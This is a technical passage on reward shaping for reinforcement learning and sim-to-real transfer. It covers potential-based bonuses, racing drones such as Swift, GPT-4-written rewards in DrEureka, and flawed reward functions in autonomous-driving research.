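Each building may have a plain bonus small enough to prevent looping, but the designer would have to know the building to find it. In this example, any bonus below about 0.84 leaves the goal as the best choice, but with a bonus of 0.8, moving the goal from five steps away to seven would make looping better again. The discount factor matters even more. At 0.99, a common setting, the bonus would have to be below about 0.19, because the robot gives more weight to later rewards and so values a long series of bonuses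 more highly.

### Where the episode ends

The potential must be zero in every state that ends the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shaping as adding a potential on one step and subtracting it on the next. No step follows the final state, so any potential it has stays in the return.

Suppose the robot is one step outside the doorway, six steps from the goal, and the potential past the doorway is 10 instead of 1. Going to the goal returns 7.74. Falling over also ends the episode, but the designer has forgotten to set the potential of a fallen robot to zero. If the robot goes through the doorway and falls over on its second step, it keeps a potential worth 0.95² × 10, or about 9.0, which is more than it gets for reaching the goal. If the potential were set correctly, falling over would return 0.

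Time limits complicate this. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that researchers routinely divide an agent's experience into episodes of limited length, which may stop anywhere. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) treat a state at the time limit like any other and keep its potential. Their episodes last up to 324 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so discounting reduces the potential left at the time limit to at most about 4% of its full size. In a ten-step episode, about 90% would remain.

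Setting the final potential to zero can also give the agent a bonus for failing. Designers often use the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential, so that it rises to zero as the agent arrives. Any step that ends the episode, even a fatal one, then raises the potential to zero. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, an agent halfway to the goal gets a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, but only about 0.12 for its best step towards the goal.

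Lava is still never the best choice, because the bonuses over the whole episode add up to the same total either way, and only the goal gives task reward. But agents have not learned this early in training, and they died in lava more than twice as often during that period when the potential was straight-line distance. These deaths are harmless in a grid world, but a robot learning on a real staircase could break before it learned to avoid the edge.

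### Bonuses the agent can earn only once

Giving the bonus only for the robot's first trip through the doorway also stops it from going back and forth. RMIT's agent was presumably rewarded this way for its partitions. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers.

Suppose the robot can reach a goal worth 10 in four steps along a corridor, or in six steps through the doorway. Without a bonus, the corridor returns 8.57 and the doorway 7.74. A single bonus of 1 on the second step of the doorway route raises its return to 8.69, so the robot takes the longer route. A detour of two steps may not matter much, but the same kind of bonus could lead a robot to carry a hot drink through a crowded room.

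The robot's state also needs to record whether it has already earned the bonus. Going through the doorway may be worthwhile only the first time, but the doorway looks the same every time. Without that record, the same action in the same state can have two different rewards, and the robot can learn only some average of them.

A reward machine supplies this memory. It is a small diagram of stages, with rules for which events cause a move between stages and how much reward each move earns. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) gives the example of an agent that must collect coffee and mail, in either order, and take them to an office. The machine starts in a stage where the agent has neither item. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to another stage but earns no reward. The agent earns a reward of 1 only when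 it reaches the office with both items. It learns the value of each action for every combination of its position and the machine's stage, so it can learn to walk past the office until it has both.

Potentials can use the same memory. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then a goal. They included the number of flags collected, n, in the state and used the potential

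Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is an estimate of how many steps the task takes. If t is 10, the potential starts at −9 and rises by 2 with each flag, then by 1 at the goal. The agent can't lose a flag, so it earns each rise only once, and the full guarantee still holds. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on every state the agent has visited so far.

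A counter alone doesn't provide the guarantee. *Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design* (Wang, Poloczek and Jiang, 2019) counts the sub-goals an agent has reached and uses a separate potential to guide it to each one. The bonuses cancel on the way to a sub-goal, but when the program switches to the next potential, the bonus doesn't include the change. The difference between the two potentials stays in the return, much like a one-time bonus. To remove it, a designer would have to define a single potential over both the state and the counter, as Ng and colleagues did with their flags.

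The form of the bonus matters more for a household robot than for a game character, because a robot can drop a cup. If the robot gets a one-time bonus for grasping the cup, it keeps the bonus after dropping the cup and gets nothing for picking it up again. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that is higher while the robot is holding the cup, the robot loses about as much reward by dropping the cup as it gained by grasping it, and it gets the bonus again when it picks the cup up.

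### What the agent learns in the time available

The theorem concerns the best possible policies, which training may not find. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives no bonuses but uses the potentials as its initial estimates of how good each state is. Given the same experience, both agents make the same updates throughout learning. For such agents, a potential therefore acts only as an initial estimate that experience can correct.

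The agent learns much faster when the potential of each state is a good guess of the return that the best policy could achieve from there. If the guess were exact, the agent would have almost nothing left to learn. A bad guess can make the agent waste time exploring the wrong places, but Parr considers the damage limited because the best policy stays the same.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice matters. Their agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava, and could see only a small area around them. All the agents used PPO with the same settings, and only the reward differed. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, while another used the length of the shortest open path.

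On the grid with lava, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents without a bonus. Straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, probably because it often directs the agent toward the obstacle instead of the gap. With ten runs per condition, some of the shortest-path potential's advantages were only narrowly statistically significant. But the two researchers cite a similar result for drones from Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose reward did not use the exact potential form. At nine metres per second, drones trained with straight-line distance never succeeded, while those trained with shortest-path distance succeeded in about 44% of trials.

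Agents did far worse with the plain bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded 20 agents for each step closer to the goal and did not penalize them for moving away, as in the bicycle example but on a grid. An agent could get a return of about 2 by going back and forth between two squares, but less than 1 by reaching the goal. None of the 20 learned the task.

But some agents with a correct potential also got stuck in loops on the grid with a wall, when they used the shortest-path potential and could see only a five-by-five area. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of negative potentials. An agent that stands still receives γΦ − Φ, which is slightly positive when Φ is negative. An agent that stayed as far from the goal as it started would collect 3.24 in undiscounted bonuses by the time limit. The discounted return accounts for this correctly, but PPO learns from shorter stretches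 of experience and from rewards that the software has rescaled. The researchers raised all the potentials by a constant so that standing still brought a small penalty, but the loops remained. This ruled out the side effect as the only cause, but they did not find the real one.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines whether the guarantees still hold when agents reuse old experience, rescale rewards, or learn from potentials that change during training. Earlier researchers had proved that a potential can change over time without affecting the best policies. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers proposed a way in 2015 to convert an arbitrary bonus into a changing potential, but others showed in 2022 that this could change the best policy. The second group suggested gradually reducing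 the bonus to zero by the end of training. This removes the reason to loop, but the agent then needs enough training without the bonus to unlearn any loops it has learned.

### The task reward and the sensors

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behaviour the task reward favours, even if it is the wrong behaviour. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for medical treatment, raises this problem with using patient mortality as the task reward. If survival alone doesn't describe good care, preserving the policies that are best for survival isn't enough. CoastRunners is a simpler example. OpenAI used the game's score as the task reward, so adding potentials would not have changed how the reward for circling the lagoon compared with the reward for finishing the race. The designers would first have had to reward finishing, and could then have used the targets as sub-goals. Even with a correct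 task reward, a trained policy may pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

A robot that keeps learning in a real building also has to compute its potentials from what it can perceive. Suppose glare on the camera makes its position estimate flicker between inside and outside the room from one step to the next. If the robot gets a plain bonus for entering, it earns a reward each time the estimate switches to inside, and it may learn to stand wherever the glare is worst. If the bonus comes from a potential instead, the robot loses it when the estimate switches back to outside. The potentials cancel even when they are wrong, provided that the robot subtracts the same estimate it added before.

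*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles uncertainty about the stage of a task by averaging the potential over the possible stages, weighted by how likely each one is. In the doorway example, if the robot's estimated chance of being inside rises from 20% to 90%, its bonus is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.2, or about 0.66. If the next image shows that it is still outside, the average potential falls to zero and the robot loses 0.9. But this works only for the bonus. If the robot mistakenly concludes that it has delivered the cup, it receives the task reward anyway, and no potential can correct that.

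Training in a simulator avoids some of these difficulties. Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed their potentials from the complete map, although the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The cancellation still works because it applies to every path, regardless of what the agent can see.

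## Moving a trained policy from a simulator to a machine

A policy trained in a simulator learns how the simulator behaves, but a real machine behaves slightly differently. Its gripper may slip where the simulated one held, or its motors may respond a few hundredths of a second late. A sub-goal reward that produces the right behaviour in simulation is useful on a robot only if that behaviour still works despite these differences.

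### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, locate the reality gap mainly in how actions change the state and in what the sensors report. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference it makes to a particular policy π:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The performance gap is J_sim − J_real, where J_sim is the policy's expected return in the simulator and J_real is its expected return in the real world. If a household robot's return averages 0.8 in a simulated kitchen and 0.5 in a real one, the gap is 0.3.

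A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap. For example, a large error in the kettle's simulated weight doesn't affect a policy that never lifts the kettle. Since no simulator can be exact, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the performance gap first. But the performance gap can't be the only target, because it is also zero for a robot that stands still and earns no reward in simulation or in the real world.

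Engineers can also check whether improvements in the simulator predict improvements on the machine by testing several policies in both and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. The closer the correlation is to 1, the better the simulator predicts the results on the machine. If it is close to 0, engineers have to test every change on the real robot, and the simulator saves little work.

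Comparing returns between the simulator and the machine requires the same reward in both, which may be impossible. Simulated rewards often rely on privileged information (exact facts available only in the simulator), such as whether two objects have collided. Many researchers therefore report the share of successful attempts instead.

### What simulators get wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of sources of error and a typical symptom for each. These are the most relevant to cars and household robots.

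| Source | Common simplification | Possible symptom on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid objects touch at a few points | A grasp slips or becomes unstable |
| Friction and mass | Fixed values, which may be wrong | Movements overshoot or stop short |
| Battery | Constant power supply | Motors produce less force than the policy needs |
| Motors | Instant response to commands | Fast movements become jerky or unstable |
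| Communication | No delays or lost messages | The robot freezes or slows down |
| Sensors | Simple random noise | The policy fails under noise that varies with light or motion |
| Wear and heat | A machine that never changes | Performance drifts and vibrations appear |
| People | Set movements and basic reactions | The policy relies on reactions that real people don't have |

Contact is especially difficult to simulate because real materials deform and can switch between sticking and slipping, while simulators use simpler models to save computing time. Batteries matter most under heavy load, when their voltage drops just as the motors need more power. A robot trained among simulated people who always step aside could learn to walk straight at people.

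A delay in carrying out commands can matter more than differences in physics between the simulator and the machine. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-light controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, changing one feature at a time. A delay of 20 to 60 seconds before the lights responded to a command typically lengthened journeys more than faulty sensors or different driving behaviour did. Few robots have delays that long, and the tests used a second simulator rather than real streets. But even a short delay can put a robot that makes fifty decisions a second several decisions behind.

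### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training makes these errors worse because it searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator. The simulated return of a policy can be written as

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated return favours policies that are good, but it also favours policies that the simulator overrates.

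Suppose 1,000 candidate policies would each earn a reward of 10 on the real machine, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that scores best in simulation will appear to earn about 13.2 but will still earn 10 on the machine. With ten candidates, the best would appear to earn about 11.5. Testing more candidates therefore widens the gap between simulated and real performance, even though the simulator and the machine stay the same.

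When candidate policies differ in quality, the simulator's errors can make a bad policy score higher than a good one. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for a small four-legged robot that had to run at two metres per second. With one of these rewards, the simulated robot reached 1.83 metres per second by dragging its hip and three of its feet along the ground, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With a reward that included safety terms, the simulated robot reached only 1.70 metres per second, but the real one averaged 1.21.

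If a sub-goal is easier to reach in simulation than on the real machine, a bonus for reaching it gives the policy another simulator error to exploit. For example, a robot might earn a grasping bonus by wedging a cup between its fingers in a way that works only with the simulator's simplified contact physics. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the best policies for the simulator's dynamics, including any that depend on the simulator's mistakes.

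### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to measure the machine and correct the simulator's parameters, which engineers call system identification. In *CORL-AUV*, Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly water slows an underwater vehicle. They drove it up to speed, cut the thrusters and recorded how it slowed down, then chose the drag values that best reproduced the recordings. The 60 straight-line runs and 30 rotations covered mostly slow movement along one axis at a time, because combined movements were hard to repeat.

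Domain randomisation instead trains the policy on many versions of the simulator, since no single version will match the real machine exactly. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for properties such as friction, mass and delay. The policy learns to maximise its average return over all these versions, so it gains little from a trick that works only at one exact level of friction. However, the policy also has to cope with simulated machines that don't exist in reality, which can make it slower or more forceful than necessary. If the ranges of values are too wide, it may not learn at all. Randomisation helps only with the properties that the engineer thought to vary.

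Another approach is to hide details that the simulator doesn't reproduce reliably from the policy. Depth images are easier to simulate accurately than colour images, so a policy that receives only depth has less to adjust to. The policy can also set a target speed for each joint while a conventional controller calculates the motor forces. But the policy then can't use information left out of its input, such as the colour of a warning light, and it has less control over the machine.

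Engineers can also keep the simulator's equations and train a second model to predict their errors from recordings of the real machine. This model can capture effects that no adjustment of friction or mass would reproduce. But training it requires accurate measurements of what the machine did, and its corrections may not apply outside the recorded conditions.

Finally, a policy can train on simulated and real data together. Aljalbout and colleagues cite successes with this approach in camera-guided robots. However, someone has to collect the real data and keep the robot working, which brings back much of the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

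Privileged information can help with several of these methods. In one common arrangement, a teacher policy learns with exact facts from the simulator, and a student policy then learns to imitate it using only the robot's sensors. The student can't copy decisions that depend on facts its sensors don't reveal.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 methods and found that none worked everywhere. The most effective methods generally estimated what had changed, such as the true number of cars behind a noisy sensor reading, while training the policy to ignore the change was usually less effective. Some methods reliably helped with delayed actions. For other errors, a method that helped on one road network could fail on another, and in some cases every method did worse than doing nothing.

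### Swift, a drone rewarded for progress

The racing drone Swift is the clearest success so far for a sub-goal reward on a physical machine. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built it to race human champions through a series of square gates (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). The champions steered identical drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Swift used its own camera and motion sensors and did all its computing on board.

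At each step of training, the simulated drone received the reward

r = r_prog + r_perc + r_cmd − r_crash

with these terms:

- **Progress:** r_prog = λ₁(d_{t−1} − d_t), where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate.
- **Perception:** r_perc = λ₂ exp(λ₃δ⁴), where δ is the angle between the camera's direction and the next gate. The reward is higher when the gate is near the centre of the image.
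- **Commands:** r_cmd = λ₄a^ω + λ₅‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖², where a^ω is the commanded rotation and a_t is the whole command. This term rewards smooth control.
- **Crash:** r_crash is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area, which also ends the episode, and 0 otherwise.

The weights λ₁ to λ₅ set the size and sign of each contribution.

The progress term resembles the bonus that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles, but it subtracts as much for flying away from the gate as it adds for flying towards it. It is potential-based shaping with −λ₁d as the potential but without the discount factor, so flying back and forth yields only a tiny gain.

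When the drone passes a gate, the distance in the formula presumably switches to the next gate without penalizing the drone for the jump in distance. Otherwise, the drone would lose a lot of reward at every gate. The progress rewards therefore don't cancel over a lap as potentials would, and they serve as the task reward. Each lap earns roughly the same reward, so a faster drone earns more in an episode of fixed length because it completes more of the course.

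The perception term exists only because the real drone has imperfect sensors. The drone estimates its position more accurately when it can see a gate, so the designers rewarded it for looking at the gates. It would not need to look at them in a simulator that supplied its exact position.

The simulator also made restarts easy, so training started each simulated drone at a randomly chosen gate, in a state close to one that an earlier drone had reached there. The drone could then practise the end of the course before mastering the beginning. The first stage of training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

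The team then corrected the simulator with real flights:

1. They flew the drone around the track with the policy from the first stage, using cameras around the track to measure its exact position. Three flights gave them about 50 seconds of data.
2. They compared the drone's own estimates of its position, speed and orientation with the measurements. These errors were partly random, so the team fitted a statistical model that could generate similar ones.
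3. They compared the drone's actual acceleration with the simulator's prediction. These errors were mostly repeatable, so the team estimated each correction from the five most similar moments in the recordings.
4. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The resulting policy raced without the external cameras. Repeating the correction with data from the new policy changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

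Kaufmann and colleagues didn't randomise the drone's dynamics when training Swift. In simulated tests, they compared Swift with a policy trained by domain randomisation, a policy with no adaptation and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. None of the three could finish a lap once the test included realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics. Swift had an advantage in this comparison because only it had learned from real flights. When the others could also use the recorded sensor errors, they completed more of the track, but only Swift finished it reliably.

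The races were three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also recorded the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. Some of its advantage came from hardware that let it respond to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. However, its camera recorded only a quarter as many images per second as theirs.

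### Racing drones since Swift

Swift needed external cameras to correct its simulator. The organisers of an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned such help and limited each autonomous drone to one forward-facing camera and motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which reached 100 kilometres per hour and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

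The official results give no finishing times for the three human pilots in their races against this drone, or for the drone in the final. But the drone finished its earlier rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the pilots' best time in their other races was 19.14 seconds. The drone was clearly faster, though neither it nor the pilots were very reliable at those speeds.

Bahnam and colleagues relied heavily on domain randomisation, varying most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40% or more for most of their policies. Average times in the simulator closely matched those on the real track, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the errors the drone made in estimating its position from images. A simulator that is accurate on one measure of performance can therefore be misleading on another, including safety.

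The published training settings appear to give the fastest policy no reward for progress, although the team made it by retraining a policy that had been rewarded for progress. If so, the progress reward helped the policy learn the course but wasn't needed for the last gain in speed.

Humans have still won some races. In *On Your Own* (2025), which also reports racing without external tracking, the human pilot won with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60. Handling opponents also remains difficult. Bahnam and colleagues' drone finished only third in a race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses racing among several drones, including races with a human pilot, but its autonomous drones got their own and their opponents' positions from external cameras.

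### Why racing suits sub-goal rewards

The rules of a drone race require the drone to pass every gate in order, so a reward for approaching the next gate is very unlikely to encourage behaviour the designer doesn't want. But a robot can fetch a cup without touching the counter on the way, so a bonus for touching the counter may make its route worse.

The gates are also easy to measure because their size and position are known, and they look much the same from one lap to the next. There is little between them to avoid, so the straight-line distance to the next gate is a good guide to progress, unlike in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid with lava. Swift even had recordings from the track where it would race, and Kaufmann and colleagues say it could fail if the lighting changed.

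Most importantly, there were no people in Swift's path. Swift lost eight of its 25 races through collisions, which damaged some drones. The same rate would be unacceptable for a kitchen robot, let alone a car. Swift also took no account of its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it had a comfortable lead. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that their work may inspire similar systems for ground vehicles and personal robots. This is a forecast, like Zambetta's remark about his Atari agent, but it is based on results from a real machine.

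### The same rewards with three models of drag

Roche and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters when the simulator is wrong. Their underwater vehicle had to visit the corners of a square in a tank, facing in a specified direction at each one. The reward at each step was

r = λ_p exp(−‖p‖²) + λ_q exp(−‖q‖²) + λ_v exp(−‖v‖²) + λ_a exp(−‖a‖²)

where p is the distance from the next corner, q is the error in orientation, v is the velocity and a is the command to the thrusters. Each term is largest when its quantity is zero, so the last two reward moving slowly and using little power.

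The team tried three sets of weights:

| Weights | Position λ_p | Orientation λ_q | Slow movement λ_v | Low thrust λ_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Aggressive | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 |

A vehicle that is far from the corner, facing the wrong way and doing nothing still earns the last two terms. These make up 26% of the largest possible reward with the conservative weights, 13% with the balanced weights and 6% with the aggressive ones. This may be why policies trained with the conservative weights often reached the correct position slowly and failed to turn to the correct angle.

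The team trained policies with each set of weights in three simulators, which differed in how they calculated drag. One treated the vehicle as a simple box. Another used the values from the real coasting runs. The third used neural networks trained on detailed calculations of water flowing around the hull, and only it included how movement in one direction causes drag in another. Calculating 10,000 samples took two days on 48 processors, but the trained networks were fast enough to use at every step.

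The policies from the water-flow simulator reached the most corners overall and were the least affected by the choice of weights. Results with the box depended heavily on the weights, while results with the measured values were mediocre for all three sets of weights. A designer who had tried only the box might have blamed the reward for failures that came largely from the simulator.

Roche and colleagues then attached 0.907 kilograms to the back of the vehicle. They had retrained a policy in each simulator with that simulator's best weights, randomising the vehicle's volume and balance enough to cover the extra load. In simulation, the policies trained with measured drag and with water-flow drag both earned about as much reward as before. In the tank, the water-flow policy reached all 15 corners in five trials, while the other two reached none. The simulator had wrongly predicted that the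 policy trained with measured drag would succeed.

The experiment shows that randomising some properties may not make up for an error in another. Randomisation might have worked if the team had also varied the drag, and the experiment covered only one vehicle and a small number of trials. Outside the tank, in a bay in the US Virgin Islands, the policy trained in the water-flow simulator strayed 19% less from the intended path and used 31% less control effort than the policy trained with the box (both medians).

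For those sea trials, the team rewrote the reward. The original position term was practically zero four metres from the target, so it gave a vehicle at that distance almost no guidance. The new reward added a broader term that was noticeable from further away, but the vehicle received most of it only when facing the target. It also added narrower terms to encourage the vehicle to cover the last few centimetres.

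### Rewards written by a language model

Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write both the reward and the ranges for domain randomisation. Their system, DrEureka, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task, the simulator's code and an instruction to consider safety, then writes several reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy with each reward, scores the policies in simulation and gives GPT-4 the results so that it can improve the rewards.
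3. The system tests the best policy while changing one physical property at a time, to find the range in which it still works.
4. GPT-4 chooses which properties to randomise and picks a range for each within those limits.
5. The system trains 16 final policies with 16 different sets of ranges, and the researchers test all of them on the real robot.

The safety instruction greatly changed the reward GPT-4 wrote for running. Without it, GPT-4 rewarded speed and penalized rotation and sudden changes in commands. The policy trained with this reward was the one that fell at the starting line. With the instruction, GPT-4 multiplied together five scores, for speed, body height, upright posture, joint limits and smoothness. A robot running at the right speed with its body 20 centimetres too low would get 37% of the reward, so going faster could no longer make up for dragging its hip.

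These are the average results on the real four-legged robot.

| Reward and randomisation | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best policy | 1.83 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's reward, full ranges from step 3 | 1.43 |
| DrEureka's reward, ranges chosen without step 3 | 0.09 |

Randomisation helped, but only with sensible ranges. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without the tests in step 3, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers recorded their speed as zero. With the full ranges from step 3, the robot used more force than it needed.

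The best policy's score somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers could identify that policy only by testing all 16 on the robot, not from simulation. Such tests might be impossible with a more fragile or dangerous robot, and the average score would then be the fairer figure.

In another test, the robot had to balance on a yoga ball, which the simulator couldn't model properly because the ball was soft. It stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory and 10.7 in simulation, where it did worse because the simulator included random pushes and a wide range of physical conditions. The real robot was also on a leash, although the person holding it tried not to support its weight.

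### Penalties for jerky and energetic motion

Swift, the underwater vehicle and the four-legged robot all received some reward for moderate or steady commands. A typical smoothness penalty is

−λ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

which grows with the square of the change between one command and the next. Doubling the change makes the penalty four times as large, so the policy learns to spread a movement over several steps. Energy penalties work similarly, using the size of the command, the force of the motors or the power they consume.

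These penalties help with transfer because simulators tend to be least accurate when motion is jerky. A simulated motor may switch from full forward to full reverse power in a single step, while a real motor takes time to respond and its gears and frame may start to vibrate. Without a penalty, a policy can learn to balance by rapidly switching the motor back and forth, which works only in simulation. A penalty steers training towards movements that the simulator predicts well. The same reasoning supports running a new robot slowly at first, which Aljalbout and colleagues also recommend.

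Smoothness and energy penalties are not potential-based, and they change which policy is best, as intended. But a large penalty can make standing still the best choice, and a small one may not be enough. For example, the reward for the robot that fell at the starting line penalised sudden changes in commands but included nothing about posture.

Some researchers build smoothness into the training algorithm instead, by penalising the policy network for giving very different commands in similar situations. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments with drones and humanoid robots in which this worked better than adding terms to the reward.

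It isn't clear that every robot needs an energy penalty. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, a robotic hand had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. Unlike the human-written reward, GPT-4's reward did not penalise motor force or work. DrEureka's policies turned the cube further on average, by 4.67 radians against 3.24, but held it for only 16.3 seconds on average, whereas the policy trained with the human-written reward never dropped it. The two also used different randomisation, so the missing penalties may not explain these results. More rotation may be worth an occasional drop when the object is a cube in a laboratory, but avoiding drops would matter more with a cup of hot tea.

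## Rewarding progress in simulated driving

A designer can reward a simulated car for passing each waypoint on a planned route. Unlike the gates in a drone race, though, these waypoints are not something the car has to pass, because the passenger only wants to arrive safely and reasonably soon. Designers have therefore rewarded many other things that tend to go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or holding a target speed.

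### Outcomes and hints

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. It distinguishes rewards that measure a desired outcome from rewards that encourage a particular way of achieving it. It advises designers to use only the first kind unless they can show that a reward of the second kind is safe, for example because it takes the potential-based form, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

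The table applies this distinction to some common rewards and penalties.

| What the reward depends on | Type | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | Outcome | No guidance until the end of the trip |
| Collisions | Outcome | The penalty may be far too small |
| Distance covered along the route | Mostly outcome | Half a trip counts as half a success |
| Distance from the lane centre | Hint | A cyclist at the edge of the lane needs more room |
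| Matching a target speed | Hint | The rule that sets the target may be wrong |
| Not changing lanes | Hint | The driver ahead is behaving erratically |
| Steering straight | Hint | The road bends |
| Overtaking | Hint | The car gains nothing by overtaking |

Some rewards are harder to classify. One of the 19 papers rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. In US states that require this by law, the reward measures an outcome, whether the car obeys the law, but elsewhere it is only a hint about how to drive.

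Rewarding progress along the route does not quite capture what passengers want, even though it looks like the safest choice of reward. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and declines the rest. Both earn the same progress reward on average, but the researchers would much rather commute with the second.

Outcomes can also conflict with each other. Rewarding low fuel use discourages hard acceleration, which is occasionally needed to avoid a crash. But the designer wants both low fuel use and few crashes, so a policy that trades one against the other is behaving as intended if the weights are right. Nobody wants a car to stay closer to the lane centre for its own sake, so doing so doesn't justify more crashes.

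### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. None of the eight separated its shaping hints from its task reward or discussed whether the hints could change the best policy. Only one discussed the harm they did. Its agent played a racing game and kept returning to the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, instead of taking the fastest line.

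The reviewers then estimated what each reward function would give for three trips: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those, the trip that ended in a crash earned more than staying parked.

These are four of the nine. The scales differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

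| Task | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Junction with a clear view of traffic (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The city-driving reward came with CARLA, a driving simulator that many later researchers have used. The reward added 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a collision that caused the maximum damage, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It subtracted 2 for ending up in the opposite lane, so a car that changed lanes and then crashed lost far more for the lane change than for the crash.

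Crashing is still not the best policy under these rewards, because arriving earns the most in every row. A collision also usually ends the episode, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. But that loss is a poor substitute for a penalty, because it depends on the distance left to travel and not on how badly people are hurt. Under the CARLA reward, without discounting, a car that crashes 500 metres from the destination loses about 500 in progress reward, while one that crashes five metres from it loses about five, even if the injuries are the same.

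The comparison with a parked car matters most when the car can't drive safely. In thick fog or on ice, a sensible driver may decide not to set out. With most of these rewards, the car would earn more by setting out and crashing halfway than by waiting for the weather to improve.

### How many kilometres per crash

Two of the nine reward functions did give less for the crash than for staying parked, so Knox and colleagues used a finer test. They calculated how often a car could crash before driving earned no more than staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the two options earn the same when

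G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

where G is the return for a trip. The distance driven per crash at this point is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

because each crash comes with p / (1 − p) complete trips and half of an incomplete one.

Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre route earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 20 for a collision. It earns 10 in total if it arrives, 5 − 20 = −15 if it crashes halfway, and 0 if it stays parked. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average if the car completes 60% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, which is one crash every 20 kilometres. A policy that crashes every 25 kilometres would therefore earn more than one that stays parked.

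In this example, the distance equals the size of the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, however long the route is. If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty has to be 500,000.

With a penalty for not moving, driving can score better than staying put at an even higher crash rate. If the car in the example also loses 5 whenever it fails to set out, the two options score equally at about 11.7 kilometres per crash instead of 20. Many driving rewards include a similar penalty, such as a small deduction at each step to discourage delay.

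The minimum acceptable distance per crash was about 1.02 and 0.11 kilometres for the two reward functions that had passed the simpler test. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a policy to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

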